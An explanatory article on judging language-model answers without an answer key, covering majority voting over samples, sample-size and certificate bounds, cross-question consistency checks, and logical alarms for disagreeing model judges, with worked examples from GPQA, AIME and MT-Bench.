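# Self-consistency and logic checks as tests of whether an AI model's answer is correct

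## What checking without an answer key means and how it is scored

Researchers usually check a large language model's answer to a mathematics or science question against an answer key that people prepared beforehand. Self-consistency and logic checks use only the model's own output instead. They test whether the model gives the same answer when asked again, whether its answers to related questions are consistent with each other, or whether it finds an error when it reviews its own solution. An answer that passes such a check may still be wrong, and researchers can measure how often that happens only on questions that have a key.

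### Why answer keys run out

Writing an answer key takes expert time. One of the creators of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, wrote in a post on an NYU website that the set cost about $120,000 to produce. Contributors earned almost $100 an hour on average, and each question took roughly two hours of paid time. Contributors were also hard to find, since people with that much knowledge mostly have good jobs already. A key can also stop being useful quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months, meaning the best models score too near the maximum for the test to separate them.

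A new problem has no answer key. For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 questions that had gone unanswered for at least two years on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Answers to 144 of them passed a screening procedure built from model judgments. When the paper appeared, human reviewers had checked 91 of those 144 and accepted answers to 10.

In research mathematics, the answer to be judged is often a long proof, and two correct proofs of the same theorem may look nothing alike. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects reports from mathematicians who have worked with models. In one project, about 80% of the arguments ChatGPT produced were wrong. In another, GPT-5 skipped details that sometimes took days to fill in. Someone qualified has to find these errors and gaps before the good ideas are usable. The paper describes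 the missing answer key as an oracle, a function $O(Q, C)$ that equals 1 if candidate solution $C$ to question $Q$ is fully correct and 0 otherwise. Checking without a key means replacing $O$ with a computable score $V(Q, C)$ and hoping that $V$ is high where $O$ is 1.

### Three families of check

Comparing a model's repeated answers to one question is informative only because the answers can differ. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens and draws one. When a setting called temperature is near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token, and higher values make it pick less likely tokens more often. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) used a temperature of 0.7. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used a temperature of 1.0 and 50 samples (complete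 answers) per question. Researchers may also prompt the model to use chain-of-thought reasoning, writing out intermediate steps before its final answer, so two samples can reach the same answer through different steps.

**Agreement across samples.** Draw $K$ samples with final answers $a_1, \dots, a_K$. The majority answer is the one that occurs most often,

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a],$$

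and the agreement rate is its share of the samples. If 40 of 50 samples end in 17, the majority answer is 17 and the agreement rate is 0.8. The usual name for this kind of agreement is self-consistency. Majority voting began as a way to raise accuracy, and the habit of reading the agreement rate as a measure of confidence came later, as Ding points out.

The method needs answers short enough to compare. Son and colleagues left it out of their study because the validity of a research solution can seldom be reduced to one label. For free-text answers, Hobelsberger and colleagues instead averaged the similarity in meaning between pairs of samples, which is a looser test. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, say repeated sampling takes too much computation to be practical for models that write thousands of tokens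 of reasoning per question. A more basic problem is that a model can repeat the same wrong answer. A wrong answer shared by at least 80% of the samples is called a high-agreement error.

**Contradictions across related questions.** This check tests whether a model's answers to different questions can all be true together. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Macaw, a question-answering model that answered yes to "Is a magpie a bird?" and "Does a bird have wings?" but no to "Does a magpie have wings?" At least one of these answers must be wrong, but the contradiction doesn't reveal which one. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) builds this principle into a general test for cases where nobody knows the truth. If Macaw had also said that birds have no wings, the check would have found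 no contradiction. A wrong answer that fits the model's other answers is a consistent error. Cheng and colleagues mention that some authors also call this kind of coherence "self-consistency", but it is a different property from agreement among samples on a single question.

In a **self-check**, the model takes a further step to inspect or grade its own solution. In the simplest version, it gives its confidence as a number between 0 and 100. In another, known as P(True), the model is shown its answer and asked whether it is true, and the score is the probability it assigns to the token "True". Nie and colleagues built a longer procedure with three stages, in which an answer has to pass each stage to reach the next. The model first infers the question from the answer and compares it with the real one, then looks for factual and logical errors, and finally judges whether the answer is correct.

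Models tend to report high confidence in their answers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled three models on mathematics problems and found that fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 0.5. Stated confidence was also concentrated near the top of the scale when the answers were wrong.

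### Where internal checking stops

The three families are all forms of internal verification, because they judge an answer using only model outputs or internal probabilities. An external checker is something outside the model that determines whether an answer is correct: an answer key, an expert, a test suite that runs a program, or a formal proof checker such as Lean, which verifies every step of a proof written in its own language.

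A second model's opinion is a borderline case. It comes from outside the first model, and Cheng and colleagues class it as external feedback, along with feedback from humans and tools. But it doesn't establish whether an answer is correct, because the second model can be wrong too, possibly for the same reason if it learned from similar text. Nie and colleagues found that OpenAI's o-series models overrated one another's answers as well as their own. A second model's verdict is therefore evidence, but someone has to measure how reliable it is, as with an agreement rate. When two models accept the same false claim, the result is false agreement. The method that Son and colleagues propose is borderline for a different reason. They show the model a candidate solution and measure how well it then solves neighbouring questions, which requires an answer key for those questions but not for the target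 question.

### The measures, on ten questions

Suppose a model answers ten questions, with ten samples each, and a key is available to score the outcome.

| Agreement rate | Questions | Majority answer right | Majority answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

*Majority accuracy* is the share of questions whose majority answer is right, here 6 of 10, or 60%. It measures the model's performance, not the check's.

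*Precision* and *coverage* measure the results of using the agreement rate to decide which answers to accept. With a threshold of 0.8, the check accepts the six unanimous answers. Coverage, the share of all questions on which it accepts an answer, is 60%. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, is 5 of 6, or 83%. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) calls the remaining 17% selective risk. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 raises coverage to 100% and reduces precision to 60%. No threshold gives coverage between 60% and 100%, because answers with tied scores pass or fail as a group, a rule that *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) also applies.

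*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. With six right and four wrong answers, there are 24 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer scores higher in 15 pairs, the two tie in 8, and the wrong answer scores higher in 1, so AUROC is (15 + 4)/24, or 0.79.

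*Rank correlation* (Spearman's ρ) is the correlation between the ranks of the scores and the ranks of the outcomes, and it lies between −1 and 1. Agreement and correctness each take only two values in this example, so the formula simplifies to (5 × 3 − 1 × 1)/24, or 0.58.

*Calibration error* asks whether the score, read as a probability, matches the observed share of right answers. The usual version, expected calibration error or ECE, sorts the $N$ answers into bins by score and averages the gaps:

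$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|,$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ answers with accuracy $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and mean score $\mathrm{conf}_b$. The unanimous bin has a score of 1.0 and an accuracy of 0.83. The other has a score of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.25. Weighted by size, the gaps come to 0.6 × 0.17 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.24. Both point the same way: the model agrees with itself more often than it is right. The choice of bins can change the figure, because gaps in opposite directions cancel when two bins merge, so ECE values from studies with different bins are only roughly comparable.

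### Good scores that leave the single answer open

Calibration and ranking are separate properties. If all ten questions get the same score of 0.6, the calibration error falls to zero, since 60% are right, but AUROC falls to 0.5. Grimbly and Wang and colleagues both warn of this case. Dividing every agreement rate by ten leaves AUROC at 0.79 but makes the scores useless as probabilities. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives an extreme example, with a perfect AUROC and no confidence above 0.001. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared more than ten confidence estimators on 347,496 pieces of model reasoning, the best at ranking answers (AUROC 0.672) was not the best calibrated.

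Relabelling 1.0 as 0.83 and 0.6 as 0.25 fixes the calibration in the example and reduces ECE to zero. But six answers still have the same score, so we can't use the scores to tell which one of them is wrong.

Harder questions lower precision even if the check works just as well as before. In the example, 5 of 6 right answers and 1 of 4 wrong ones pass the threshold. At those rates, if the model gets only 60 of 600 questions right, the check accepts 50 right answers and 135 wrong ones. Precision falls from 83% to 27%, while AUROC stays at 0.79 because it does not depend on the share of right answers. A precision measured on school mathematics therefore cannot be assumed to hold for open problems, where most attempts fail.

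Ranking models is easier than judging single answers, because a check can rank models correctly even if most of the answers it passes are wrong, as long as better models' answers pass more often. Nie and colleagues tested their procedures on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test with an answer key. About 13% of the answers were correct. Their strongest procedure based on OpenAI's o3 ranked five answering models in the same order as the answer key, but only 31% of the answers it accepted were correct. That is more than double the starting rate, but still a poor reason to believe any particular answer. Weaker checkers ranked the models in the wrong order.

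### GPQA Diamond and AIME

GPQA Diamond, one of two benchmarks that recur in this research, consists of 198 four-option, graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, selected from a larger set of 448, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Two other experts in the field tried each question, as did skilled non-experts with access to the web. A question entered the Diamond set if most of the non-experts got it wrong and either both experts answered it correctly or one did and the other had made a demonstrable mistake. The answer key is imperfect. The benchmark's creator, writing for NYU, estimated that between 74% and 100% of the questions are sound, probably near the top of that range.

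AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for students who did very well in an earlier round. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) gives them three hours to answer 15 questions, and every answer is an integer from 0 to 999.

Agreement means something different on GPQA and AIME because their answer formats differ. GPQA has four options, so some letter must take at least a quarter of the samples. Ding therefore puts the floor near 1/4, though 50 random guesses would typically give an agreement rate of about 0.3. A model that defaults to one letter on questions it cannot solve would have a far higher rate. AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so 50 random guesses would seldom contain any value more than twice, an agreement rate of 0.04. High agreement on AIME thus cannot come from random guessing, but it can come from a mistake repeated in every sample.

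The best current models answer nearly every question on both tests correctly. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists a top score of 96.3%, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark* lists a top score of 99.0%. Two other leaderboards, Vals AI's *AIME* and Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, have stopped adding new models because performance has saturated. A model that scores 96.3% gets about seven of the 198 GPQA questions wrong, and a few of those may be errors in the answer key. That is too few to show how well a check catches mistakes, so useful measurements on these two tests have to come from models that get a sizable share of the questions wrong.

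## When agreement among samples implies a correct answer

The theory of majority voting dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet asked how the size of a jury affects its chance of reaching the right verdict. His theorem assumes two possible verdicts, one of them right, and jurors who vote independently, each with the same probability $p$ of being right. As the jury grows, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 if $p$ is above one half and falls toward 0 if $p$ is below one half.

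Samples from a language model can be treated like jurors' votes. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 60% of its samples. A majority vote of three is right if all three samples are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), for a total of 64.8%. A vote of five is right 68.3% of the time, and a vote of 101 about 98%. If only 40% of the samples are right, votes of three, five and 101 are right 35.2%, 31.7% and about 2% of the time. *Odds Law* (2026) states the general rule that if each sample is right with probability $p$ above one half, a majority vote of $n$ samples is right with probability at least $1 - \exp(-2n(p - \tfrac12)^2)$, and if $p$ is below one half, the vote is wrong with at least that probability.

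Human jurors may violate the theorem's assumption of independence, because they hear the same lawyers and talk to each other. Separate samples drawn from a model with the same prompt satisfy it, but only given a fixed model and question. A misconception that the model absorbed in training affects every sample by lowering $p$, the probability that a single sample is correct. The doubtful assumption for a model is therefore that $p$ exceeds one half, and nobody can check that without knowing the right answer.

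### More than two possible answers

Most questions have more than two possible answers, so the right one can win the vote with less than half of the samples. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, credit this extension of Condorcet's theorem to List and Goodin (2001). As samples accumulate, each answer's share of them approaches the probability that the model produces it, so the most probable answer, called the mode, ends up in the lead. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of fourteen wrong answers 5% of the time, the vote converges on the right answer even though 70% of the samples are wrong.

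A majority vote among samples can also converge on a wrong answer. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a fact-checking test in which GPT-3.5 chose the right label with probability 34% and a particular wrong label with probability 56%. As the number of samples grows, the vote becomes almost certain to choose the wrong label.

Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, prove that as the number of samples grows, the probability that the vote picks the right answer approaches 1 exponentially fast if that answer is the model's most likely one, and approaches 0 exponentially fast if a wrong answer is. They also drew nine samples per problem on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. The vote chose a wrong answer on 28.4% of the problems for GPT-4.1-mini and 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.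 On 6.6% of all problems, for each model, the vote failed even though the right answer appeared in at least one sample. Li and Long cut every sample off at 1,024 tokens, so some of these failures may be unfinished solutions rather than mistaken ones.

### The same agreement on right and wrong answers

Suppose a test consists of yes-or-no questions. On 70% of them the model is right in 60% of its samples, and on the other 30% it is right in 40%. A single sample scores 54% on average, a majority vote of three samples scores 55.9%, and a vote of five scores 57.3%. With more samples the score approaches 70%, because the vote ends up right on all the questions in the first group and wrong on all those in the second.

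The agreement rate cannot separate the two kinds. The model favours one answer by 60 to 40 in both, so a split of four to one, say, is equally likely whether the favoured answer is right or wrong. These are the possible outcomes with five samples:

| Split of five votes | Share of questions | Majority answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 57.6% | 54.0% |
| 4 to 1 | 33.6% | 60.9% |
| 5 to 0 | 8.8% | 65.3% |

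Unanimous answers are right more often than narrow majorities here, because a lopsided vote makes it more likely that the majority answer is the one the model favours. But the favoured answer is right on only 70% of the questions, so no vote split can make the majority answer more than 70% likely to be correct. With hundreds of samples per question, the agreement rate settles near 0.6 on every question and no longer helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

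The table also shows a bias in small samples. The average agreement rate over the three rows is 70%, but the model's probability for its favoured answer is only 60%. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) proves that this always happens unless the model gives the same answer every time. The majority answer is whichever one came out ahead, partly by luck, and that luck inflates its share. The paper suggests instead using the share of *pairs* of samples that agree, which is an unbiased estimate of the probability that two fresh samples match. In this example, that probability is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.

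### How many samples a narrow lead requires

Let $\delta$ be the gap between the model's probabilities for its two most likely answers, and $k$ the number of possible answers. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan show that the majority answer differs from the mode with probability at most $(k-1)e^{-n\delta^2/2}$. To push that probability down to $\varepsilon$, it is enough to draw

$$n \ge \frac{2}{\delta^2}\,\log\frac{k-1}{\varepsilon}$$

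samples. For $\varepsilon$ = 0.05 the formula gives these numbers:

| Gap between top two answers | 2 possible answers | 4 (as on GPQA) | 1,000 (as on AIME) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 38 | 52 | 124 |
| 0.20 | 150 | 205 | 496 |
| 0.10 | 600 | 819 | 1,981 |
| 0.02 | 14,979 | 20,472 | 49,513 |

Halving the gap between the top two answers quadruples the number of samples needed, while going from two possible answers to a thousand only a little more than triples it. If the top two answers are exactly tied, no number of samples is enough. The formula overestimates the number needed. For two answers at 60% and 40%, an exact calculation gives about 65 samples rather than the formula's 150.

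The number of samples needed depends on the sum of the top two answers' probabilities as well as the gap between them. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan estimate that their stopping rule needs roughly $2(p_1+p_2)\log(1/\varepsilon)/(p_1-p_2)^2$ samples, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are those probabilities. At $\varepsilon$ = 0.05, two answers at 60% and 40% need about 150 samples. Two answers at 30% and 10% have the same gap but need only about 60, because fewer votes go to the runner-up and the lead fluctuates less.

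An appendix to *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) had already derived an inverse-square rule. If the two most likely answers have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, it takes about $4/(p_1-p_2)^2$ samples to tell them apart at 95% confidence. The accuracy of voting therefore levels off early, because further votes don't change the result once the leader is clear, although the chance that at least one sample is right keeps rising.

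### What a certificate certifies

In practice nobody knows $p_1$ and $p_2$ in advance, so the formula cannot be used to decide when to stop sampling. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan propose the Martingale Majority Certificate, a rule that checks the votes after every sample. It keeps two scores, both starting at 1. One compares the leading answer with the runner-up, and the other compares it with all the remaining answers combined. A vote for the leader raises both scores, and a vote for the other side of a comparison lowers that score. If the leader has no real advantage in a comparison, that score cannot grow on average, and by a theorem of Jean Ville's, the probability that it ever reaches $1/\varepsilon$ is at most $\varepsilon$. Sampling stops when both scores reach that level, which is 20 for $\varepsilon$ = 0.05. If the budget runs out first, the rule issues no certificate.

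If the samples are independent and there is a single most likely answer, then with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ the reported answer is the one this model is most likely to give to this prompt at these sampling settings. This guarantee doesn't depend on whether the answer is true. The paper describes the sample-size formula as guaranteeing that the majority vote is "correct", which can mislead, because the proof is about the probability that the vote matches the model's most likely answer.

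Cordero-Encinar and Duncan argue that if the only thing to go on is the model's own distribution over answers, choosing the mode minimises the expected number of errors. The argument treats the frequency of an answer as the probability that it is true. That is sensible when no other information is available, but it is also the assumption in dispute. Their results on MATH-500 show how much frequency and correctness can differ. Going from 10 to 100 samples raised the majority accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before any extra training, only from 61.6% to 62.2%. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B went from 36.0% to 36.6%. More sampling therefore does not remove most of the remaining errors.

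In *CITE*, Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026) call their guarantee "distinct from answer correctness". Their method addresses a weakness of the earlier certificate, which requires the leader to beat all the answers outside the top two put together. An answer with 20% of the votes may be far ahead of every rival and still fail that test if the other votes are scattered. In a simulation meant to resemble a language model's answers, the older rule certified at most 0.2% of cases within 2,048 samples, while CITE certified 93% within 512. CITE tests an answer chosen beforehand, which must beat the runner-up and also be more probable than any answer that has not appeared yet. The second requirement matters because, after 50 samples at $\varepsilon$ = 0.05, CITE's bound still allows an unseen answer to have a probability of almost 12%.

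A certificate can require many samples even when the model gives the same answer every time. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) derives a rule that, at the 5% level, cannot stop before the 53rd sample, even if all the samples agree. The paper's experiments allowed only 20 samples, so the rule would never have stopped early. Other rules can stop sooner. CITE needed about 12 samples on average on emergency-room triage questions, where one model's answers were highly concentrated.

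Independence can fail too. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, 2026) considers samples that branch from a shared opening stretch of reasoning. Such samples are correlated, and a certificate computed from them applies only to answers that continue from that opening. A different opening might lead to a different most common answer. If the correlation between samples is $\rho$, then $n$ of them carry as much information about the model's overall behaviour as $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent samples, which is never more than $1/\rho$. With a correlation of 0.25, for example, a thousand samples carry less information than four independent ones.

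The same problem arises when someone uses certificates for single questions to make a claim about a whole benchmark. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe found that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its most common answer to AIME questions less than half the time on average. Yet on 24% of the questions, the votes were lopsided enough to pass a statistical test at the 5% level. Each pass may be sound for its own question, but it doesn't show that the model agrees with itself on AIME in general.

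### Stopping early without a guarantee

*Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced Adaptive-Consistency, which uses less computation but gives up the strict guarantee. After each sample, it estimates how likely it is that the most common answer so far is really the model's most probable answer. The full version starts by treating every possible set of answer probabilities as equally plausible, then updates on the votes using a Dirichlet distribution. The paper mainly uses a version that compares only the two most common answers, which reduces the calculation to a Beta distribution. Sampling stops when the estimate passes 0.95 or, in most of the experiments, after 40 samples.

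By this formula, sampling can stop after four identical answers, which give an estimate of 96.9%. If one answer differs, sampling continues to the seventh sample, when a split of six to one gives 96.5%. Across 17 datasets, the method used on average less than a third as many samples as a fixed budget, with almost no loss of accuracy.

However, the 0.95 threshold does not limit the rule's error rate to 5%. If a model gives two answers with equal probability, its first four samples agree one time in eight. The rule then stops because it calculates a 97% probability that the sampled answer is the model's more likely one, even though both are equally likely. Checking after every sample creates repeated opportunities for such a run to occur by chance. Unlike Ville's theorem, the Beta formula does not account for these repeated checks.

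A stopping rule that keeps the accuracy of the full vote also keeps its mistakes. If a wrong answer has 90% of the probability, the rule will usually stop within a few samples and return it. In Ding's data, nearly half of GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers on GPQA were wrong. A quick stop therefore indicates that the model's samples mostly agree, but it doesn't show that the question was easy.

### When more votes lower accuracy

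Voting helps on some questions and hurts on others, so its effect on a whole test depends on the mix of questions. Chen and colleagues call a question easy if unlimited voting gets it right and hard if unlimited voting gets it wrong. For example, a two-answer test might have 60% easy questions, on which each sample is right 85% of the time, and 40% hard questions, on which each sample is right 40% of the time.

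| Votes per question | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the test | 67.0% | 70.4% | 71.1% | 70.9% | 60.0% |

Accuracy peaks at five votes and then falls below that of a single sample. With five samples, the vote is already right 97% of the time on the easy questions, so there is little left to gain. On the hard questions it is still right 32% of the time, and further votes take most of that away. Chen and colleagues derive a formula in which each additional pair of votes changes accuracy on a group of questions by an amount proportional to $(2p-1)\,[p(1-p)]^{M}$, where $M = (n+1)/2$ and $n$ is the current number of votes. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.1275 for the easy questions ($p$ = 0.85) and 0.24 for the hard ones ($p$ = 0.4), so the gains shrink faster than the losses. In the earlier example, with 60% and 40%, the two factors were equal, so gains and losses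 shrank at the same rate and accuracy rose steadily to 70%.

Accuracy can also fall at first and then rise as votes are added. If 40% of the questions are easy, with a 65% chance that each sample is correct, and the rest are hard, with a 10% chance, accuracy drops from 32% with one vote to 30.4% with three, then climbs towards 40% with more. Someone who tried only one and three votes would conclude that voting lowers accuracy on this test.

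Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's accuracy on AVeriTeC, the fact-checking test mentioned above, rose and then fell as they increased the number of calls from 2 to 1,000. The model is old, but the effect follows from the arithmetic and can appear with any model that is given both easy and hard questions. They also show that the best number of votes can be estimated from a small set of questions with an answer key. The key is needed because the votes alone aren't enough to identify which questions are hard.

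### From most probable to true

The missing assumption is that the model gives the true answer to the question more often than it gives any single wrong answer. If that holds, the mode is the true answer, and every result above about finding the mode also applies to finding the true answer. Sampling can't test this assumption. If a model answers 17 in 80% of its samples and 19 in the rest, the votes would be the same whether the true answer was 17 or 19.

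Researchers can at least use an answer key to estimate how often the assumption holds on similar questions. Li and Long use labelled problems to certify accuracy itself. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, they used 659 problems with known answers to choose a five-sample vote for GPT-4.1-mini and to show with 95% confidence that its error rate was at most 10.9%. The measured error rate on the remaining problems was 3.9%. The certificate covers the average error rate over problems drawn from the same source, not whether the answer to any particular problem is correct.

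Khanbayov and Kurban found a condition on the distribution of a model's errors under which agreement does guarantee that an individual answer is correct. Suppose no wrong answer accounts for more than a fraction $1/L$ of the total probability of being wrong. Since that total is at most 1, no wrong answer can have a probability above $1/L$, so any answer that does must be correct. For example, if no wrong answer has more than a third of the wrong probability, $L$ is 3 and any answer with a probability above one third is correct. If all the wrong probability can fall on one answer, $L$ is 1 and no level of agreement is enough.

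They estimated $L$ for three models that read charts, using charts with known answers redrawn in eight styles. On the questions where the most common answer was wrong, the median $L$ was between 1.33 and 1.50, which corresponds to a threshold of 67% to 75%. The median cannot safely support a guarantee, because on about half of these questions the errors were more concentrated than the median implies. A wrong answer with 90% of the probability implies an $L$ of at most 1.11, so errors with high agreement occur where the condition is weakest. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so $L$ is always 1 and even unanimous samples cannot prove the answer correct by this method.

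## What contradictions can prove when the truth is unknown

If a model's answers contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, even when nobody knows the truth. Answers that agree may all be right or all be wrong. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds a theory of evaluation on this asymmetry. If two experts disagree on any test question, they can't both have perfect scores, but if they agree on every question, any score is still possible.

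Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions and disagree on four. Exactly one of them is wrong on each of those four, which makes four errors. On the other six, they are either both right or both wrong, which adds between zero and twelve errors. Together they therefore make between 4 and 16 errors in 20 answers, so their average accuracy is between 20% and 80%. If they agreed on all ten questions, it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

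### Rules that link one question to another

Fluri and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a single model. Their test needs a relation $P$ between questions that forces a relation $Q$ between the true answers. For example, a team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so its probability of surviving is at least as high as its probability of winning. For questions $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with unknown true answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the rule is

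$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \implies Q(y_1, \dots, y_n).$$

The true answers satisfy $Q$, so if the model's answers violate it, at least one of them is wrong. A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage has made a mistake, whatever Argentina's real chances are. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses self-contradictions to calculate, without labels, a lower bound on the errors two models share.

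When the answers are numbers, a contradiction also shows how large the error must be at minimum. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.7 and its opposite 0.5, the two errors add up to at least 0.2, so at least one of the forecasts is off by 0.1 or more.

A contradiction between forecasts doesn't prove that they are badly calibrated. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) gives the example of an event that happens half the time. The forecasts for the event are always 0 or 1 and always right, while the forecasts for its opposite are always 0.5. Both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated, yet each pair adds up to 0.5 or 1.5 rather than 1.

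The proof also depends on the rule being correct. If a paraphrase slightly changes the meaning of a question, different answers to the two versions may both be right. Fluri and colleagues checked their machine-written paraphrases by hand but acknowledge they may have missed some bad ones.

Researchers tested consistency checks in three areas where the right answer is hard to establish, including chess. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero plays far better than any human and scores positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). If a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game. Yet on 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, Leela's scores for different orientations of the same board differed by more than 0.25. A search designed to find bad cases found the largest discrepancies up to nine times as often as random sampling did, so finding no contradictions on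 random questions is weak evidence that none exist.

When GPT-4 estimated the probabilities of an event and its opposite, which should add up to 1, the sum was off by more than 0.2 on 10.9% of question pairs. On a harder check, based on Bayes' rule for conditional probabilities, it committed strong violations in 58.8% of cases. These contradictions prove that some forecasts were wrong, but measuring the forecasts' overall accuracy would require knowing the outcomes.

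In the legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo made bail decisions for 1,560 suspects and for versions of them with better or worse criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail to the original suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record. Fluri and colleagues suggest that such violations were rare because each case had only a few features, which makes it easy to apply a simple rule consistently. The rule may still be a bad one, since a model that denied bail to everybody would have no violations.

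### Which scores fit the observed answers

Corrada-Emmanuel asks how much can be learned from even less information, namely how often a classifier gives each answer. In his example, a classifier labels ten items "a" or "b". A scorecard for it consists of three numbers: how many items are truly "a", how many of those it labels correctly, and how many true "b" items it labels correctly. If $q$ items are truly "a", the number of correct "a" labels can be anything from 0 to $q$, and the number of correct "b" labels anything from 0 to $10-q$. The number of conceivable scorecards is therefore

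$$\sum_{q=0}^{10} (q+1)(11-q) = 286.$$

Now suppose that the classifier has answered "a" four times and "b" six times. It can't have more than four correct "a" labels or six correct "b" labels, which leaves 210 scorecards. (One passage of the paper prints 235.)

A further condition removes most of these. Every true "a" item received either a correct "a" label or a wrong "b" label. If $A$ is the number of correct "a" labels and $B$ the number of correct "b" labels, there are $6-B$ wrong "b" labels, so

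$$q = A + (6 - B).$$

Choosing $A$ and $B$ thus determines $q$. $A$ can take five values, from 0 to 4, and $B$ can take seven, from 0 to 6, so 5 × 7 = 35 scorecards remain.

For example, three correct "a" labels, one correct "b" label and seven true "a" items can't occur together, even though none of these numbers is too large by itself. If only one of the six "b" labels is correct, the other five belong to true "a" items. Adding the three correctly labeled "a" items gives eight true "a" items, not seven.

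The counts from one classifier rule out 251 of 286 scorecards, but the remaining 35 include every total score from zero to ten. All ten labels may be correct if the key has four "a" items and six "b" items, and all ten may be wrong if it has six "a" items and four "b" items. The counts therefore put no limit on the classifier's overall accuracy. A useful limit requires a second classifier that answers differently.

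### An alarm for judges that disagree

Developers often use one language model to judge another's output, and then have no answer key for the judge. Corrada-Emmanuel's alarm can show that at least one of two judges falls short of a required accuracy. It checks whether both judges could meet the requirement on every label under each possible composition of the answer key. If no composition allows this, at least one judge must be failing.

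*Logical Alarms for Misaligned Classifiers*, in the documentation for the NTQR software, gives an example in which two judges label ten items "a" or "b" and each must be more than 50% accurate on each label. One judge answers "a" twice and "b" eight times, and the other does the reverse. With only two "a" answers, the first judge can get more than half of the true "a" items right only if there are at most three of them. By the same argument, the second judge can meet the requirement only if there are at most three true "b" items. Together these limits allow at most six items, but the test has ten, so the judges can't both meet the requirement and the alarm fires. If the second judge instead answers "a" three times, the alarm does not fire, because an answer key with two "a" items would allow the first judge a perfect score and the second only one error.

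*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) applies the test to three models that graded 281 answers Google's PaLM 2 had given to arithmetic problems. Mistral Large marked 27 answers as incorrect, while GPT-4 Turbo marked 234 as incorrect and 47 as correct. If Mistral Large caught more than half of the incorrect answers, there were at most 53 of them. If GPT-4 Turbo recognised more than half of the correct answers, there were at most 93 of those. That allows for at most 146 answers, but there were 281, so both conditions can't hold and the alarm fires without anyone solving the arithmetic problems.

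The answer key shows that both judges failed. Mistral Large caught only 26 of the 237 incorrect answers, and GPT-4 Turbo recognised 21 of the 44 correct ones. But when a third judge, Claude Haiku, replaced GPT-4 Turbo, the alarm did not go off, even though Mistral Large had missed 89% of the incorrect answers. Claude Haiku marked 146 answers as incorrect and Mistral Large marked 27, a difference too small to rule out every answer key under which both judges would pass.

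Corrada-Emmanuel's 2025 example uses 25 items from MT-Bench, a dataset for testing model judges. For each item, a judge sees two outputs and chooses one of three labels, "a", "b" or "tie". The judges in the example are GPT-4 and the people who created MT-Bench.

| Source of the labels | "a" | "b" | "tie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench's creators | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| Vote of human experts, used as the key | 4 | 14 | 7 |

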